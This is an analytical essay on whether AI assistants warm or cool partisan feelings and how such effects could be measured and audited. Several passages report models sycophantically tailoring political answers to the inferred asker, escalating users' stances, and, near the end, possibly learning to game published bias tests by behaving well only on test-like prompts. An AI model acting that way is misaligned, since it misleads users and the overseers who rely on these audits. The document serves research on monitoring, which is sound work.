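*Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) pooled the results of 77 treatments from 25 earlier studies. The average treatment improved feelings toward the other party by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. Dartmouth's account of the same research, *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), reports that three quarters of the effect disappeared within a week and almost all of it within two.

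| Treatment | Immediate effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Outgroup chatbot (Lira Luttges and colleagues) | 9.75 degrees | 11% after one week |
| Average of 77 treatments (Holliday and colleagues) | 5.4 points | 25% after one week, almost nothing after two |
| Megastudy (Voelkel and colleagues) | 5.0 points | 32% after two weeks, among the treatments retested |
| Conversation about a perfect day (Santoro and Broockman) | 9 degrees | No detectable effect after three months |

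The megastudy's effects lasted much longer than the pooled average. If the same share of an effect survives each week, 32% after two weeks means about 57% after one (0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.32), more than twice the 25% in the pooled analysis. But Voelkel and colleagues mostly retested their strongest treatments, and they observe that larger effects were more likely to last, so 32% is probably too high for the typical treatment.

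### Does repetition help?

People can talk to an assistant every day, so it matters whether repeated treatments build on each other. Holliday and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In one, with 3,500 people, some participants received several treatments in one sitting. In the other, with more than 5,000, some received "booster shots" over time. Neither approach produced substantially larger or longer-lasting reductions in animosity.

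Hall, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Durably reducing partisan animosity through multiple scalable treatments*, reached a more hopeful result. Over one week, participants received three short treatments, which showed members of the two parties getting along, gave accurate information about each side's views, and described similarities between the parties. Animosity was still lower at least a month later. It also fell toward a member of the other party whom participants knew personally and had named before the treatments.

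Hall and colleagues found that an effect remained after a month, while Holliday and colleagues found that repeating a treatment added little to it. Both could be true if one of Hall and colleagues' three treatments was unusually durable on its own, or if variety matters more than repetition. The second explanation would favor assistants, because a conversation can cover new material each week, but no experiment has tested it with weekly conversations.

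### A worked estimate

Suppose that each weekly conversation with an outgroup chatbot raises a user's rating of the other party by e degrees, and that a share s of any accumulated gain survives each week. Call the gain that remains just before the next conversation x. The conversation raises it to x + e, and a week later s × (x + e) is left. The gain stops growing when the amount left equals the amount the user started the week with:

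s × (x + e) = x, so x = e × s / (1 − s)

Lira Luttges and colleagues found an initial effect (e) of 9.75 degrees, of which 1.03 degrees remained after one week, so the share remaining (s) is about 0.11. The upper confidence limit for the remaining effect, 2.47 degrees, gives an s of 0.25, the same share as in the pooled analysis of 77 treatments. The table shows how the gain develops, in degrees.

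| Conversation | s = 0.11, just after | s = 0.11, a week later | s = 0.25, just after | s = 0.25, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.8 | 1.1 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| Second | 10.8 | 1.2 | 12.2 | 3.0 |
| Third | 10.9 | 1.2 | 12.8 | 3.2 |
| Long run | 11.0 | 1.2 | 13.0 | 3.3 |

By the third conversation, users have almost reached the long-run level. If a tenth of all adults take part and nobody else changes, the national average rises by 0.12 degrees, or by 0.33 with the higher survival rate. The confidence interval extends just below zero, so there may be no lasting gain.

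Affective polarization has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year over the long run, so a national gain of 0.12 degrees would offset about two and a half months of that rise, and a gain of 0.33 degrees about six and a half months. The offset happens only once, because if the trend continues, polarization rises another 0.6 degrees the following year while the users' gain doesn't grow. That gain lasts while they keep talking to the chatbot and disappears soon after they stop.

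#### How much to trust the estimate

Several of the assumptions make the estimate too high. It gives the fiftieth conversation the same effect as the first, although a person can learn only once that most Republicans care about the environment. The experiments on booster shots also suggest diminishing returns. The 9.75-degree figure comes from Democrats alone. In the earlier study of both parties, which had no control group, ratings rose by only 4.3 degrees. Using that figure would reduce the users' lasting gain from 1.2 degrees to about 0.5. Some of the immediate warmth may also have been politeness toward the researchers.

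Other choices make the estimate too low. It uses users' feelings just before the next conversation, when they are least warm. If the gain faded smoothly, users would average 4.4 degrees warmer over the week, and the national average would be 0.44 degrees higher, or about nine months of the trend. But if most of the gain vanished within hours, the weekly average for users would be close to 1.2 degrees. Lira Luttges and colleagues did not measure feelings between the end of the conversation and the follow-up a week later, so either is possible.

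The formula also assumes that every gain eventually fades to nothing. If each conversation instead left a permanent gain of a tenth of a degree, a year of weekly conversations would add 5 degrees, and the total would still be growing. The one-week follow-up could not have detected a gain that small, since its margin of error was about 1.4 degrees. Only an experiment lasting months can show whether small permanent changes accumulate.

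The lasting effect depends heavily on how often people talk to the chatbot. Someone who talks to it once every five weeks would keep almost none of the gain between conversations, even at the higher survival rate. Applying the same rate of fading to daily conversations gives a lasting gain of 26 degrees, about as much as the gap has grown since 1978. That result is not credible, so the assumption that every conversation adds the same gain must fail when conversations are frequent.

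The share of people who take part is even less certain than the survival rate. If the 8% in Pew's estimate all talked to an outgroup chatbot weekly, the national gain would be about 0.1 degrees. If the 40% in the highest estimate did, the gain would be about 0.5 degrees, or 1.3 with the higher survival rate. But those surveys counted anyone who had used AI for election information. Someone who asked ChatGPT about a ballot measure in October may never return to the subject, and almost certainly did not ask it to speak as a member of the other party.

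The estimate therefore applies to a product that few people use today. Nobody has measured e for an ordinary assistant that answers questions about policy, because the main experiments recorded opinions rather than feelings.

### People who never use the chatbot

The estimate assumes that people who don't talk to the chatbot stay the same. But someone who has warmed toward the other party may treat its members better, and they may warm in return. In the choice study by Lira Luttges and colleagues, an outgroup chatbot led about six more people in every hundred to choose a conversation with a real opponent.

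This indirect effect is probably small. Even if each of those six conversations warmed the other person by 9 degrees, as talking about a perfect day did in Santoro and Broockman's experiment, the total would be 54 degrees for every hundred users, compared with the 975 degrees the users themselves would have gained immediately after their own conversations. The alternative offered in the choice study was also thinking about death, which may have made a real conversation more appealing than it is in everyday life.

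Assistants may reach more non-users through people who write for an audience. ISD points out that journalists, campaigns and election officials increasingly use AI for research and content production, and that it has become a primary tool for checking facts on social media. A reporter who asks an assistant what Republican voters think about immigration could pass its answer on to thousands of readers, whether the answer corrects or repeats a stereotype. People can also spread hostile material this way if they use an assistant to write angry posts.

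Large-scale use would also spread side effects that a small experiment might miss. In the megastudy, four treatments increased support for undemocratic practices, three of which also reduced partisan animosity. One of these three told people that Democrats and Republicans both belong to an exhausted majority, and it was the second most effective treatment at reducing animosity. A company that adopted it after looking only at thermometer ratings could increase support for undemocratic practices without noticing.

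### Politicians and media that adapt

Sean Westwood, senior author on the pooled analysis, argues that efforts to change individuals face "a powerful, unending tide" as long as outrage wins votes and viewers. Dartmouth contrasts the average treatment's 5.3% improvement, which soon faded, with a 7% increase in animosity between the 2016 and 2020 elections. On this view, campaign advertisements and angry broadcasts would work against any warmth toward the other party that people gained from talking to a chatbot.

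Voelkel and colleagues also expect lasting change to require structural or institutional interventions, and they suggest changing political rhetoric, journalism, education and the content that social media feeds promote. An assistant is in some ways more like these interventions than like a short survey treatment, because people use it repeatedly and its maker can change it for everyone. But an assistant doesn't change what politicians gain from attacking each other.

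Those incentives could change if assistants became a main source of political information. If assistants regularly corrected a politician's false accusations, the politician might make fewer of them. Campaigns might instead focus on influencing the assistants, as the websites posing as local news may already have done in the 2026 midterms. An experiment with a few thousand survey participants would not show either response, because it is too small to change a politician's strategy.

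### Time moved from feeds to assistants

Time spent with an assistant may replace time on social media. If feeds make people hostile, that alone could reduce affective polarization. Researchers have tested part of this idea by paying people to leave social media.

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day. People spent more time offline, including with friends and family, and knew less about the news. Their policy opinions became less polarized, but affective polarization did not fall significantly.

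Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They randomly assigned some users to leave the platform for six weeks and a control group to leave for one. The effects on affective and issue polarization were close to zero, and the experiment was large enough to estimate them precisely. Leaving either platform did reduce political participation, mainly online.

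Asimovic and colleagues (2021) paid people in Bosnia and Herzegovina to stay off Facebook during the week that commemorates the Srebrenica genocide. Those who left came to regard other ethnic groups less favorably than those who stayed did. One plausible reason is that some of them had little contact with those groups offline. Ethnic groups differ from political parties, but the result suggests that whatever replaces a feed may not be friendlier.

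If giving up Facebook for six weeks leaves partisan dislike unchanged, replacing half an hour of Facebook a day with an assistant would probably change it little, unless the assistant itself has an effect. The result could be different for X, where moving hostile posts down the feed made people slightly warmer toward the other party within a week. But re-ranking feeds on three platforms for six months had only a small effect.

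None of these experiments gave people an assistant in place of their feed. They also left everyone else on the platform, so they cannot show what would happen if a whole country switched from feeds to assistants. In that case, posts that attack the other party would lose much of their audience, and people might stop writing them.

### Why there is no matching estimate for hostility

The same formula would apply to an assistant that made people colder toward the other party, but researchers haven't measured e or s for such an assistant. Kim and colleagues came closest, with the chatbot that shared the user's party and opinion. They used the people who talked to it as the baseline for their later survey, so the published comparisons don't show how much of the slight widening in the thermometer gap lasted.

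Adding hostile posts to people's feeds on X made them feel colder toward the opposing party. But the experiment tested posts by other people, not conversations with an assistant, and it did not measure feelings again weeks later.

Increases in hostility are also harder to study. People who already rate the other party at 0 on the feeling thermometer can't give a lower rating if they become more hostile, and researchers have good ethical reasons not to spend months making people angrier.

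Hostility may not fade as quickly as warmth. Lira Luttges and colleagues expected the warming effect in their study to shrink because people form their feelings about the parties over years, and the media presumably reinforce those feelings every day. The same reinforcement might preserve new hostility. Agreeable conversations may also be more common, because people prefer chatbots that validate them and rarely seek out ones that speak for the other party.

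A small effect could then matter. In the estimate above, a tenth of adults gain 9.75 degrees from each weekly conversation. If four tenths had a weekly conversation that made them colder, and the effect faded at the same rate, a cooling of about 2.4 degrees per conversation would cancel the whole national benefit. Nobody has measured whether an ordinary assistant cools its users by even a fraction of that amount.

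## How the effects could be monitored

To find out whether ordinary assistants make people colder or warmer toward the other party, researchers would need to regularly measure what assistants write, how people use them, and how users' feelings change. Companies and outside researchers already test what assistants write, because doing so takes few resources. Hardly anyone tracks users' feelings, the only one of the three measures that would directly show a change in affective polarization.

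| What to watch | Method | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What assistants write | Send each assistant the same political prompts and score the answers | Low through a developer interface, higher in the consumer product | Whether real users get such answers, and how they react |
| How people use assistants | Collect conversations that users donate, or have companies publish summaries | Moderate for researchers, low for companies | What users feel afterwards, and whatever they choose not to donate |
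| What happens to users | Survey the same people repeatedly while varying their use at random | High, because the effects are probably small | Why feelings changed, unless researchers also see the conversations |

### Even-handedness tests by the companies

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses pairs of prompts. One prompt might ask the assistant to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy, and the other to argue for the Republicans'. A second AI model, the grader, compares the answers. If one side gets three detailed paragraphs and the other gets a few bullet points, the pair scores badly for even-handedness. The grader also checks whether each answer acknowledges opposing views and whether the assistant refused to help.

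Anthropic tested models with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The models acknowledged opposing views much less often. Opus 4.1 did so most, in 46% of its answers. Anthropic repeats the test before each launch and reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6 in a 2026 update on its election safeguards.

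An assistant could score high on even-handedness and still make users more hostile. Suppose one user asks for a tirade against Republicans and another asks for one against Democrats. If the assistant wrote two equally vicious tirades, it could get a perfect score, even though each might make its reader more hostile.

OpenAI's test comes closer to the problem. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) covers 100 topics with five questions each, from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question asks what role the border plays, the charged liberal one complains of "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one claims that the country is being invaded. The grader looks for five faults:

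- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance, which OpenAI calls user escalation
- presenting political opinions as the assistant's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to answer without good reason

User escalation is the most relevant of these, because an assistant that repeats an angry partisan's framing in stronger words could plausibly deepen the anger. OpenAI found little bias in answers to neutral or slightly slanted questions and moderate bias in answers to charged ones. Strongly charged liberal questions had the largest effect. Escalation was one of the three most common faults. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% better than their predecessors.

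OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If, hypothetically, 1% of responses were political, up to 1% of those could be biased. At the estimated rate, a billion responses of all kinds would include up to 100,000 biased ones. The test also leaves out answers that depend on web search, so it would miss ChatGPT's use of partisan websites that pose as local news.

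Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, argues that a close reading of OpenAI's paper does not match the company's talk of objectivity. Much of the test concerns how ChatGPT responds to a user's politics, which is a strength for anyone worried about polarization.

### Who seems to be asking

Tests of models' political leanings usually include no information about who is asking, though this can change the answers substantially. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six leading models three standard political questionnaires and changed only the asker's self-description. On the 500 survey questions that most divide the parties, between 70% and 77% of the models' answers were closer to Democrats' views than to Republicans' when the asker gave no identity. The share fell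 to between 14% and 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

The models had less room to move left, which explains part of the asymmetry. But they also seem to have answered anonymous askers as if they wanted a liberal answer. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the asker, 94% of the responses named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. A model's account of its behavior is weak evidence about the cause. Still, anyone monitoring assistants should send every prompt under several identities, because an anonymous questionnaire does not show what an assistant would tell a committed Republican or Democrat.

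*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used invented users who reveal their politics through small talk, since few people tell an assistant their ideology outright. The users then ask a political question, press twice for a direct answer, and finally ask the assistant to guess their ideology on a scale from 0 to 10. The topics included abortion, Catalan independence and, as a control, pineapple on pizza. Grok accommodated conservative users but gave centrist answers to liberals, even on subjects such as gun control, on which the user had revealed no opinion. The assistants' behavior also changed from one version to the next, so a single audit soon goes out of date.

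Assistants can also learn a user's politics from memory. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a way to isolate the effect of memory on the sources an assistant cites. The auditor writes different memories for the assistant, for example that the user is a Republican or distrusts mainstream media, and keeps the question and search results the same. Any consistent difference in the sources cited must then come from the memories. The Princeton audit before the midterms, which found a slight tilt toward the user's own party, instead used real accounts with real histories. This is more realistic but makes it harder to tell which memory caused a difference.

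### The developer interface and the consumer product

Most tests go through an API, or developer interface, which is fast and cheap, but the answers can differ from those in the app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts through the API and the app to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They used nine sets of questions, covering areas including general knowledge, social bias and sycophancy. On average, the models scored 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and repeated answers agreed 2.1 points more often. For ChatGPT, the difference in performance between the API and the app was about as large as that between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4.

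The consumer app adds hidden instructions, safety filters and other layers that an API request may leave out. The researchers tried to reproduce the app's behavior by adding published copies of the hidden instructions and changing the randomness and reasoning settings. This changed some answers but did not reliably close the gap between the app and the API. Part of the gap may come from differences in model version, which the researchers could not rule out.

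They had also turned off memory and, where possible, web search, so the difference between ordinary use and API tests is probably larger than they measured. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) found similar differences in answers to health questions and makes the same point about memory and customization. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which compares chat interfaces with APIs, warns that API tests cannot show enough about long conversations with real users.

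Testing the app is slow because the companies limit its use. Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent at most 150 prompts every three hours to stay within those limits. At that pace, the 2,700 prompts in Anthropic's test would take 54 hours for one assistant, or more than 11 days if the auditor asked everything five times. A university could manage this, but the auditor would have to repeat the test for every assistant, every important update and several types of user.

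### Looking for contempt

None of these tests directly measures contempt for the other party's supporters. Researchers could measure it with the classifier that Piccardi and colleagues used to detect partisan animosity in posts on X. In their study, a post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight attitudes on their list.

That threshold suits furious posts better than an assistant's prose. An answer that calmly agrees that Republicans are cruel might express only one or two of the attitudes and so fall below it. Reporting each attitude separately would be better. In an exploratory analysis of the feeds, three of the attitudes predicted colder feelings toward the other party: partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and biased evaluation of politicized facts. Monitoring could start with those.

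The classifier should score the user's message and the assistant's answer separately. The assistant has cooled the conversation if an angry message expresses three of the attitudes and the answer expresses none, and has inflamed it if a mild message gets a hostile answer. Human raters would have to check the classifier again on this new material, because an answer may quote an insult to criticize it, and contempt can be polite.

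The classifier's count would also be misleading if contemptuous answers were rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 answers are contemptuous, and that the classifier catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag 2,088 answers, of which only 90, or about one in 23, would be contemptuous. People would therefore have to read the flagged answers before anyone published a figure.

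The prompts matter as much as the classifier. An assistant is unlikely to insult anyone when answering a question about tax rates, so the test needs prompts about the other party's supporters. Each of these invented examples would also have a version about Democrats.

| Prompt | An answer would be contemptuous if it |
|---|---|
| "Why do Republicans oppose this gun law?" | explained their view by stupidity or malice and left out the reasons they give |
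| "Republicans don't care when children die." | agreed and supplied examples |
| "My brother voted Republican. Should I stop seeing him?" | treated his vote as proof of bad character |
| "Write a post that makes Republican voters look like monsters." | insulted the voters instead of criticizing a policy or politician |

For these prompts, auditors should report both the difference between the answers about each party, which shows slant, and the average contempt for both parties. The average is needed because an assistant that insults both parties equally would show no slant.

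### How people use assistants

Contemptuous answers have little effect if users rarely ask the questions that produce them. Researchers can learn what people ask by inviting them to donate their conversations. They can help protect donors' privacy as the audit by the Center for Information Technology Policy did, by letting participants hide whatever they wish and then using a program to remove sensitive information. The researchers wrote the questions for that audit, whereas donated histories would show users' own questions. However, people may withhold the conversations in which they were angriest.

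People can also talk differently when they know someone will read the conversation. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) dealt with this by asking participants for their conversations only at the end of the study. A political study could do the same.

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows what researchers can learn from conversations alone. It compares conversations from shortly before and after the result of the 2024 American presidential election. The news brought more politics into conversations inside and outside the United States, but changed how people expressed themselves mainly among Americans. The study's measure of affective polarization jumped by 0.55 points on its scale. This reflects what people wrote and does not show that an assistant made them angrier. The election itself is the obvious cause, and different people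 may have turned to an assistant once the result was known.

Companies can cover far more conversations if a language model, rather than staff, reads each one and writes a short description of its subject and tone, leaving out names and other details. The company then groups similar descriptions and publishes only those groups that contain many users. It could report how often people complain about the other party, how often they ask for help attacking it, and whether the assistant's answers are more or less hostile than the users' messages. Outsiders would still depend on the company's choice of categories, and the model that writes the descriptions could miss subtle contempt, as the classifier could.

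### Following users over time

To find out whether assistants change how people feel about political parties, researchers have to survey users more than once. In the simplest design, they ask the same people about both parties every few months and link the answers to records of their assistant use. Stray and colleagues did this with social media, collecting 196 million items from participants' feeds alongside three rounds of surveys. A correlation between use and feelings would not by itself show causation, because an election campaign could make people angrier and also give them more to ask about.

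Random assignment can solve this problem in several ways.

In an encouragement design, researchers offer a random half of the participants a free subscription or a small payment for using an assistant. They cannot control who uses it, so they compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not. Suppose the offer raises the share of regular users from 40% to 60% and lowers the average thermometer gap by 0.02 SD. If the offer affects the gap only through use of the assistant, the average fall among people who became regular users because of it is 0.02 ÷ 0.20, or 0.1 SD.

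A company could withhold one feature, such as memory, from a random group of users while everyone keeps the assistant. Gauthier and colleagues similarly assigned X users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed. This design measures the effect of the feature, which is often what a company needs to know, but not the effect of the assistant as a whole.

**Model updates.** A company can give a new model to a random tenth of its users a few weeks before the rest and compare the two groups. Outsiders can compare surveys from before and after a release, as Wang and colleagues did with Reddit comments from before and after ChatGPT's launch. Without random assignment, news from the same weeks could explain any change. The flattering version of GPT-4o released in April 2025 would have been a good test for a survey already under way, but OpenAI withdrew it within days, which left little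 time for feelings to change.

Researchers have used parts of these designs, but no published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine months of ordinary use with a measure of affective polarization. The companion study randomly assigned people to spend at least ten minutes a day using the chatbot Replika or playing word games, and surveyed them again four weeks after that period ended. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly varied whether people typed or spoke to a chatbot and what they talked about, and measured outcomes including loneliness and emotional dependence. Both studies show that people will follow instructions about chatbot use for an extended period, but neither was about politics.

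The political experiments were shorter. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) randomly assigned people to research political topics with a chatbot or a search engine, and measured trust and signs of extremism before and after. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher surveyed California voters three times around the November 2024 election, giving some a chatbot that drew on the official voter guide and others an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot helped people answer detailed questions about ballot measures. Adding two feeling thermometers to a study like this would cost very little.

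*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes almost exactly the missing experiment. For six months, one group would use an assistant freely, another would use the same assistant with instructions to present several perspectives, and a control group would not receive it. Affective polarization would be a main outcome. The study's weakness is its small planned sample of 600 to 900 people.

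### How many people a study needs

Suppose that researchers assign n people to each of two groups. If the spread of the outcome is 1 SD, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of √(2/n). An estimate must be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. To have an 80% chance of passing that line, the true effect d must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

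d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n), so n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.68 / d²

Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people. Surveying the same people beforehand greatly reduces the number needed, because people who dislike the other party in March usually still dislike it in September. If answers to the two surveys have a correlation of r, accounting for the earlier answers multiplies the required number by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.8, the study needs only 36% as many people (1 − 0.64 = 0.36).

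| True effect | People per group | With a baseline survey (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 SD | 17,400 | 6,300 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,270 | 2,260 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 560 |
| 0.2 SD | 390 | 140 |

The top row is the realistic one to plan for, since six months of re-ranked feeds changed affective polarization by about 0.03 SD. An effect that small is worth detecting, because in the feed experiment it included a fall of about 1.5 degrees in the thermometer gap, equivalent to about two and a half years of the American trend. With 200 to 300 people per group, the proposed six-month experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.14 to 0.17 SD or more, five or six times as large, even with a baseline survey.

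Participants also drop out. Only 22% of the people who installed the extension in Stray and colleagues' study answered the final survey. At that rate, ending with two groups of 6,300 would require recruiting more than 57,000 people, and paying each ten dollars would cost over half a million dollars.

Encouragement designs need even more participants. In the example above, an effect of 0.1 SD on the people who took up the offer became 0.02 SD across the whole group, which would take 39,200 people per group to detect, or 14,100 with a baseline survey. Testing whether the effect differs between Democrats and Republicans would take about four times as many people as testing for an average effect of the same size.

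A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily measure these effects. It could delay an update for a random group, ask a small share of users with and without the update to rate how warmly they feel toward each party, and publish the difference between the groups. Universities would struggle to do this without the company's cooperation, so independent monitoring would depend partly on the rules for researchers' access.

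### Who could require or permit monitoring

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Act. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot designated this way, and that its search function averaged about 159 million monthly users in the EU.

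OpenAI will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights and electoral processes. It will also have to submit to independent audits and share data with regulators and approved researchers. A company that violates the rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The extra duties do not yet apply in early December 2026, because the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives the deadline as January 2027, although Hajdari gives it as the end of November.

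Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that, under Article 40(4), approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks or to judge whether OpenAI's response to them is adequate. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is already using this provision to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Article 40(12) gives a wider group, including researchers at nonprofits, a right to publicly accessible data. That right is less useful here because most conversations with an assistant are private.

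Two legal questions could limit political research. Affective polarization is not among the risks the Commission lists, so researchers would have to argue that hostility between parties threatens elections or civic discourse. It is also unclear how far the designation extends beyond web search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think its ordinary chat function may count as a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess. If it doesn't count, researchers could get data on answers that cite websites but not on conversations that don't trigger a search.

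Researchers would also learn little about Democrats and Republicans from European users' data. The United States has no comparable system for giving researchers access. Its main federal rule on political neutrality is the executive order that limits government purchases to neutral models. The order gives companies a commercial reason to appear neutral, but it does not open consumer products to researchers or require anyone to measure users' feelings.

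OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests a few months after the order, during what Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) calls a complicated battle over chatbots' political answers. Neutrality of this kind could discourage some helpful behavior. Fortune (2025) notes that Anthropic has trained Claude not to push users to "challenge their perspectives". This protects people from unwanted persuasion, but an assistant that follows this training too strictly might also fail to correct a user's false belief about the other party.

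*Challenges of Auditing* proposes that regulators require companies to give researchers an API that reproduces the consumer product, including the layers that ordinary API requests leave out. Without such access, only the companies can assess what their users receive. The paper makes this argument about health, but it applies to polarization too, and the rule would help in any country.

### Privacy, self-assessment and targets

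Conversations with an assistant can reveal illnesses, family quarrels and debts as well as political views. A database linking these conversations to party and voting intentions would be valuable to campaigns and dangerous if a vindictive government obtained it. The proposed six-month experiment would record only the topics of conversations and store identities separately. This protects people well, but researchers could not tell from topics alone whether an answer was contemptuous. A compromise would be to run the classifier on the user's device and send researchers only the scores.

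Companies that test themselves choose the prompts, the grader and what to publish. In Anthropic's main analysis, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the answers, including its own. Two competitors' models still ranked above Claude, and when Anthropic used GPT-5 to grade part of the data, its scores correlated at 0.86 with Claude's. The two graders agreed on individual pairs of answers 92% of the time, compared with 85% among human graders. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because both models could make the same mistakes. The comparison was also uneven, because Anthropic tested Claude with its instructions on political neutrality but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic has published its prompts and grading method, so outsiders can rerun the test under fairer conditions.

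Publishing a test creates a different problem, because a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it (Goodhart's law). OpenAI built its evaluation both to test and to train its models, and Anthropic rewards Claude in training for even-handed traits. A model could learn to add a sentence beginning with "however" to every political answer, which would raise its score for acknowledging opposing views without making the answer fairer. It could also learn to behave well on prompts that resemble a test while still flattering users in ordinary conversation.

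Outside auditors can make this harder by keeping some prompts secret, replacing them often and testing long conversations in the consumer product. Surveys of users are harder to game, but they can still be gamed. If a company trained its assistant to raise users' ratings of the other party, the assistant might do so by steering people away from politics or hiding real reasons for disagreement. Companies could reduce that risk by using the surveys to decide whether to release or withdraw an update, and never as a reward in training.
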